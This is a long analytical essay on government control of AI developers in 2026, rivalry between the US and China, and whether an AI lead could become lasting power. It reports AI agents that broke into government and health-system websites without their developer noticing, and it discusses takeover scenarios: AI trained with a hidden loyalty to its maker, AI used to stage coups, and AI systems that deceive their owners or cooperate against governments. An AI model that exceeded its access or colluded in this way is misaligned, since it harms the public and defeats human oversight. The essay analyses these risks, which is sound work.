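The government had already clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from government contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*).

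EFF, a digital rights group, sees the designation and the export order as arbitrary treatment of one company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed. A grudge against Anthropic can't explain that request, although only Anthropic received a legal order.

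The government's measures in 2026 varied greatly in what they required.

| Measure | What it required | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, early 2026 | Excluded Anthropic from government contracts | Government agencies, as customers |
| Executive order, 2 June | Agencies had to design a review process that developers could choose to join | Nobody, against a developer that declined |
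| Export order, 12 June | Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner used the two models | Commerce Department |
| Terms for lifting the order, 30 June | Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity | Unclear, though the department could try to restore the controls |
| White House commitments, 29 September | Companies made a "morally binding" promise of internal controls and outside audits | The companies' own boards |

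The June executive order set up a voluntary framework in which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, according to Compliance Week, a trade publication. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days before the Commerce Department required a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) therefore questions how voluntary the reviews are. Developers may now cooperate because they have seen what happened to Anthropic, even though the order doesn't require them to.

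The September commitments were much weaker. About twenty executives and investors, including the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, attended a White House lunch. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the agreement recommends a team to prevent unintended break-ins by AI systems and an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said this committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, promised "consequences" for breaking the agreement but didn't name any.

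### Do governments always take control?

Grogan argued in March that AI was coming under government authority, as earlier military technologies had, because of its capabilities and not because anyone planned it. On this view, no government will let a private company decide for long who may use a technology that affects national survival. The events of June fit this prediction in one respect, since Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily but complied within hours of receiving a legal order.

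The government also began to influence which customers AI companies could serve. Officials approved the organisations that regained access to Mythos, and OpenAI told the government which partners would receive GPT-5.6. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that some of Anthropic's main rivals now let the government approve who may use their most powerful models. If this continues, a few officials could decide which companies get the best tools for defending or attacking computer networks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that such restrictions can become political leverage over the industry.

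But "always" is too strong. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which it classed as a munition. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with open-weight models, which anyone can copy. The June order was also unlike the Atomic Energy Act, which made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country. Anthropic kept its models throughout and continued to improve them.

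The quick reversal also suggests that the government had not secured lasting control. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal to similar capabilities being available elsewhere. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) notes that it followed a report that a new Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable as Mythos. The government's official reason was that Anthropic had dealt with the risks, so nobody outside the government knows how much foreign competition mattered. If foreign competition did matter, rivalry with China was first a reason to restrict the models and then a reason to release them.

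### What governments need from the companies

Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI developers hold most of the knowledge about what their models can do, which makes them indispensable partners for governments and powers in their own right. He also points out that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times what the federal government spent on non-military AI research in the 2025 financial year. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it excludes military research and includes private investment in much more than research.

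The Pentagon dispute supports Segal's view. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for setting conditions on its models, even as American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. In June, too, the government needed companies at every stage. Amazon found the jailbreak, Anthropic built the new filter, and both helped officials assess the evidence. Government researchers could test the safeguards but could not have repaired them without Anthropic. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) attributes the government's use of such blunt tools to the lack of a standard process for judging security risks.

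The incidents behind the September commitments fit this view less well. Görgen reports that OpenAI's AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator without OpenAI noticing, and that an independent laboratory discovered it. So companies don't always know more than outsiders about what their systems are doing. In another case, OpenAI did know more. It learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September.

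The self-policing terms would keep that advantage with the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how developers report incidents. A government that doesn't receive the reports can still order a shutdown, but it will have trouble knowing when one is justified. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a federal law on AI, officials will keep stretching export controls and supply-chain rules to cover it.

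These events support a narrower claim than either theory makes. The US government can quickly block a model that an American company runs on its own computers, but the company still decides how to build the model and knows the most about its faults. The government's power to block models came from an existing law and an urgent security scare. Competition between AI companies did little to create that power, except by producing models with hacking abilities that officials feared.

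### China's hold over its developers

There is less doubt in China that the government is in charge. Segal thinks the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and directs private companies towards it, even though the companies' interests don't always match the Party's. According to Compliance Week, China has controlled the release of AI models since 2023. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must submit security assessments and register their algorithms with regulators.

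*Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an official French advisory body, finds that the American government's approach now closely resembles China's. American companies can still resist more openly, however. Anthropic disputed the June order in public and took the Pentagon to court, which a Chinese developer could hardly do. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling shares days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

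The Ant case was about finance, and the Party censored the internet long before the current AI race, so foreign rivalry can't be the main source of the Party's power over companies. Yet China has let its developers publish many of their best models as open weights, which neither the developer nor the Party can take back. So the government with more power over its companies has given up more control over models already released. China could still forbid future releases, and Woodward and Rogoyski think it might if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

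### What dependent countries can do

America's allies lost access to Fable along with everyone else. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that researchers, companies and hospitals had been using. At the G7 summit a few days later, French President Emmanuel Macron urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, Newsday reported. He also discussed giving allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

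Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe, since it may have reflected a real security concern. He may be right, but a British hospital would have lost the service whatever the motive.

Most countries cannot build an equivalent model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Even at the lower rate, a national programme would need eight times as much money after three years to keep up. Mistral, Europe's strongest AI developer, was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion in June (Fortune, *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026), a month after Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to team up with countries such as Canada and Singapore, but Euronews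 (2026) found that European governments were far from agreeing on how much to spend.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several cheaper protections:

- **Guaranteed access:** a government can negotiate terms that limit when the supplier's home country may interrupt the service. Such a promise is only as reliable as the government that makes it.
- **Local computing power:** a country can run models in its own data centres. This helps only if it also holds the weights, because a data centre in Paris can't run a model that stays in California.
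- **Open-weight models:** a downloaded copy keeps working whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but its replacement would probably have to come from China.
- **Shared systems:** neighbouring countries can pool money and experts, though they then have to agree on who may use the result.

They also recommend ordinary computer security, which needs no foreign permission. The AI-run attacks seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. A hospital that fixes these will be harder to attack, even if it loses access to the best model.

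## Whether advanced AI would turn a lead into lasting control

A country that loses access to a foreign AI model today still has its army, its tax revenue and other suppliers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a company with a large enough lead in AI might threaten all of these. She begins with defence. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and software developers now need AI to find and fix the flaws that other AI systems can discover. If one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, the police and the armed forces might be able to protect themselves against it only with AI from the same company.

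Cotra describes two ways a company could exploit this. It could sell the government AI trained to obey the company's chief executive, which would be like the government employing foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threaten the US military.

The claim that competition would end in lasting control for one holder rests on five premises:

1. Rivals will keep racing.
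2. AI that does AI research will widen the leader's lead.
3. Followers can't close the gap by theft, copying or open-weight models.
4. The leader can turn a large lead into military, economic or political power.
5. That power will last.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 33% chance that all of them were true. At 50% each, the chance would be about 3%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but moderate doubt about each premise leads to much greater doubt about the whole argument. Even a 3% chance would be a serious risk if the outcome were irreversible.

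### Will rivals keep racing?

The race continues even though some of the people running it want it to slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors.

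States have the same problem with higher stakes. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), argues that a voluntary pause between great powers is unlikely to work, because armed forces want the hacking skills that would trigger the pause and neither side could check whether the other had stopped. Officials might accept a 10% risk of losing control of an AI system if the alternative was falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

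Racing a rival state could also lead a government to merge its own competing AI companies. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, imagines the United States putting all its AI development under one council for fear that China will overtake it. The leading company gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies the AI systems that advise the other members. This part of the scenario is plausible because a commission set up by the US Congress has already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the idea, arguing that China could easily see such a project from orbit and would not wait for it to succeed. But if a government did merge its AI companies, rivalry between states would directly concentrate control among firms, even without superintelligence.

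### How a six-month lead could grow

Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. The table measures capability in months of progress at the old pace, so the leader starts at 6 and the follower at 0.

| What happens to the pace | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old pace | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| The leader doubles its pace | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| The leader doubles its pace, and the follower does so six months later | 30 | 18 | 12 |

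If only the leader speeds up, its lead triples within a year. But the follower may speed up too, once its AI reaches the level at which the leader's research accelerated. The follower then stays six months behind, but that gap now represents twice as much progress. Cotra's argument depends on this difference between a lead in time and a lead in capability.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI taking over AI research completely, with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

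### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most complete outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

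The size of the speed-up is highly uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation gave 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low. At 1.4 times the old pace, the leader in the example would be about 11 months ahead after a year, and at 1.1 times it would be about 7 months ahead.

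METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

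Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the record of public models alone could reflect a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Data on unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, so a rival who sees only a company's public models could underestimate its lead.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its AI agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for customers.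 Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. DeepMind may have sped up since October, or the two statements may be based on different standards.

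Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has developed this argument, though some colleagues disagree. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half deciding what to test and interpreting results. If AI made coding instantaneous but left the other work unchanged, she could at most double her output.

AI assistance probably speeds up research at some companies, but the evidence that it makes a leader more dominant is much weaker. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its competitors, and Anthropic's lead would grow only if the others sped up less. Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI when it overtook OpenAI in capability, so AI assistance may help a follower catch up as readily as it helps a leader pull away. Followers can also buy much of the same help. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities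 are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and found that the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months.

### Could followers steal or copy their way back?

One successful theft could erase most of a long lead. Suppose the leader has a lead of 18 months of progress and a rival steals its best model. If the rival needs three months to start using the model, and the leader is moving at twice its old pace, the gap falls to six months of progress. The rival can then use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

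Hendrycks and colleagues think theft would be fairly easy. They write that spying on most AI companies would take only an undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the workplace messaging service. Research ideas are harder to protect than models, because employees take the ideas with them when they change jobs. Anthropic evidently thinks its knowledge could help competitors, since it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up their work.

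Anyone who stole an advanced AI model would still need chips to run it. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run about a tenth as many copies of the model to do research, and would fall behind again unless it kept stealing. China is in roughly this position relative to the United States, though Chinese developers also have skilled human researchers.

Open-weight models help followers who can't steal the leading models, but they are also months behind them. If AI progress accelerated, the same delay would leave their users further behind in capability. A developer could also keep its best model for internal use, so that outsiders couldn't train a copy on its answers.

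Cotra's first remedy is a rule that companies must sell access to any model they use internally. Competitors could then use the leader's models but would not possess them, and the leader could still run far more copies than its customers. The rule could also put dangerous hacking tools on sale sooner. Cotra acknowledges that an outside body would have to check compliance.

Theft and copying make it unlikely that a single company or country could keep the knowledge needed to build advanced AI to itself for many years. But they help those who already have large data centres much more than others. The most likely result of competition may therefore be a few leaders close together and many countries far behind, as happened with advanced fighter aircraft.

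### How a lead could become power

The Manhattan Project needed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours argues that a large AI workforce could remove this need, along with the need to convince all those people that a plan is acceptable. It describes three routes by which a small group could then gain power:

- **Taking over institutions:** a head of state could order military AI to carry out a coup, if its makers had trained it to obey that person and not the law. A company could hide a loyalty to itself in the AI it sells to an army. A group with a strong advantage in hacking could disable the army's AI systems or take control of them.
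- **Growing richer than everyone else:** if AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to care about voters' wages or health. A single company or state might even come to produce more than the rest of the world combined.
- **Distorting what people know:** if people relied on AI advisers to make sense of fast-moving events, subtly biased advice could keep them from noticing who was gaining power.

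Gaining control through economic growth would take years, even if the growth were extraordinary. A company that started with 1% of world output and doubled its size relative to everyone else every year would pass half the total after seven years and 99% after fourteen. Throughout that time, it would have to keep its technology from competitors and avoid being broken up by a government. A coup would be much faster. Some past coups needed only a few battalions because the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene, but coups in mature democracies are extremely rare.

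Overpowering a nuclear-armed state would be harder still. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also remove that deterrence. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader might need to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down whatever survived its attack. China has about 620 warheads, so stopping 99% of them would still leave about six. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) concludes that it is not at all clear that AI could meet all the necessary conditions. A state without nuclear weapons would not have the protection of nuclear deterrence.

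Institutions might also slow the effects of advanced AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. An army has to test a new weapon, train people to use it and rewrite its plans. If that takes years, competitors and regulators have time to respond.

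This argument works best for companies that need customers to change how they work. It works less well for a developer that uses its AI internally to do research, design weapons or break into computers, because that developer wouldn't have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to adopt anything. Competition could also make institutions less careful. An army that normally takes ten years to approve a weapon might approve it in one year if it thought its enemy already had.

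A lead in AI currently gives a company much less power than Cotra's scenario requires. Anthropic withdrew its best models within hours of receiving a letter from the US government in June 2026. A reader commenting on Cotra's essay predicts that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies before any company can overpower them. Nationalisation would protect the state from the company, but it could leave a few officials with the same workforce of obedient AI systems.

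### Would rivals sabotage a leader?

A rival might attack before it found out how powerful the leader could become. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will disable any AI project that threatens to give one of them sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could escalate in steps:

1. Spy on the project to learn what it is doing.
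2. Secretly damage it, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data.
3. Openly attack a data centre's computers, cooling or power supply through hacking.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power station.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The leader would have trouble protecting its data centres. No current defence can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think the threat of such attacks already acts as a deterrent by default. This deterrence could delay superintelligence while states agreed on inspections.

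If the threat worked, each great power could block the others' most ambitious AI projects, and control would remain divided among them. Countries too weak to threaten a foreign data centre could not block projects this way.

The main difficulty is knowing when to attack. METR had months of access to private data, yet its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) could conclude only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less. From outside, a data centre serving customers looks much like one training a dangerous new model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to help tell them apart, but a leader close to success would have the strongest reason to refuse.

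The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* are also less encouraging than they seem. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. States did sabotage and later bomb Iran's nuclear sites, but the attackers were much stronger than Iran. Stopping the leader in an AI race could require a weaker state to attack a stronger, nuclear-armed one. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is, and place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely.

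Deterrence could also weaken over time. If AI became better at defending computers than at breaking into them, the leader would benefit first. A rival that expected this would have to attack early, when the evidence was weakest, or give up its best chance.

### Could a leader promise restraint?

The United States could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use superior AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest explore how it might make that promise believable. The government could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models learn to follow, or change its own procedures so that no small group could use the most powerful systems. More speculatively, it could give up its ability to attack and make that decision hard to reverse, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee".

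Even an imperfect promise can prevent a war. Suppose a rival would start a war only if it saw at least a 20% chance that American AI would destroy it. It thinks there is an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States will get one, and a 50% chance that the United States would then attack. The product is 28%, so the rival goes to war. If American promises reduced the last figure from 50% to 30%, the product would fall to about 17% and the rival would not start a war.

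Such promises are hard to believe because AI could change the incentives to keep them. If the United States would lose $1 trillion in trade by breaking a promise, that would be a serious penalty today, but it might seem trivial once AI had made the US economy many times larger. An aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then attack. A peaceful government might lose an election, or become more aggressive as domination came within reach. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not be enough if a rival was sure that the United States both would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

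Most of these measures apply to the government, but companies build the AI. Patell and Guest reply that the government may buy or take over what the companies develop, and that foreign rivals may see little difference between the companies and the government. When DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the world's best players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the victory as evidence of American state power, even though DeepMind was a British company owned by Google.

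### Would the power last?

Rulers have often lost power because soldiers disobeyed, workers went on strike, a rival grew stronger or the ruler died. Stead and Hobbs's framework includes several ways AI could remove these limits. Automated armies and factories would make rulers less dependent on soldiers and workers. A growing lead in AI could shut out foreign challengers, and a society might come to depend on the leader's systems so completely that switching them off would do too much harm. 80,000 Hours adds that AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

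Automation could help a state keep control, because an automated army would have no conscripts to rebel. Qin's conquest of China left it with no rival states, but the dynasty lasted only about fifteen years. The rebellion that helped destroy it began among conscripts who, according to the historian Sima Qian, faced execution because floods had made them late.

A lead could still disappear before the leader turned it into lasting power. In the example with a doubled pace, the leader is 18 months of progress ahead after a year. If its research then stalled because further improvements were too difficult, a follower at the old pace would catch up in 18 months, so the leader would have only that long to gain a more durable advantage. The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, and the United States never used it to stop the Soviet programme.

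The AI might also refuse to serve its owner. 80,000 Hours points out that fear of this could deter people from using AI to seize power. Cotra is less reassured, because if the American and Chinese armed forces both relied on AI systems that didn't share their goals, those systems might cooperate against both governments. Control would then be highly concentrated, but in the AI systems rather than in any state, company or office.

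Cotra's second remedy is to train AI models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal checks to stop a chief executive from secretly changing the training. This could make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But a ruler who could rewrite the law would still have obedient AI, so the remedy would work best in countries whose courts and legislatures were already independent.

### What nuclear comparisons can show

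Many proposals for preventing a monopoly on AI, including deterrence by sabotage, borrow from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history and concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. The comparison provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, warnings about failed policies such as the Baruch Plan, and examples of radical proposals that governments once took seriously.

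These comparisons can't show how likely an AI monopoly is or how long it would last. There was only one race for the first atomic bomb, and nobody can rerun it with stricter secrecy or different leaders. Hatz's selection also favours the analogy, because she included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations, and scholars who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write one.

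Several features of AI have no close counterpart in nuclear weapons or satellites:

- **It can help to improve itself.** A larger nuclear arsenal doesn't design better warheads, and a satellite doesn't invent a better rocket. AI can already do part of the research that produces its successor.
- **Anyone who has a model can copy it.** Stealing the design of a bomb or satellite still leaves the thief with years of construction. A stolen AI model works as soon as the thief has enough chips, and its developer can't recall an open-weight model.
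- **The same system does civilian and military work.** Satellites also serve both purposes, but one AI model can write software, advise a minister and plan a cyberattack. Inspectors could count its chips more easily than they could tell what it was doing.
- **It can replace the people who carry out orders.** Even a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons needs officers to launch them. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of officers, officials and engineers.
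- **It may pursue goals of its own.** A warhead can explode by accident, but it can't deceive its owner or cooperate with an enemy's warheads.

Hatz also reports that many scholars see the leading role of private companies as a major difference that sets AI apart from nuclear weapons, which states controlled from the beginning. Satellites are a better comparison. SpaceX built the world's largest satellite network, and its owner denied Ukraine coverage for a wartime attack. Neither the network nor the denial depended on AI that could improve itself or replace an army.
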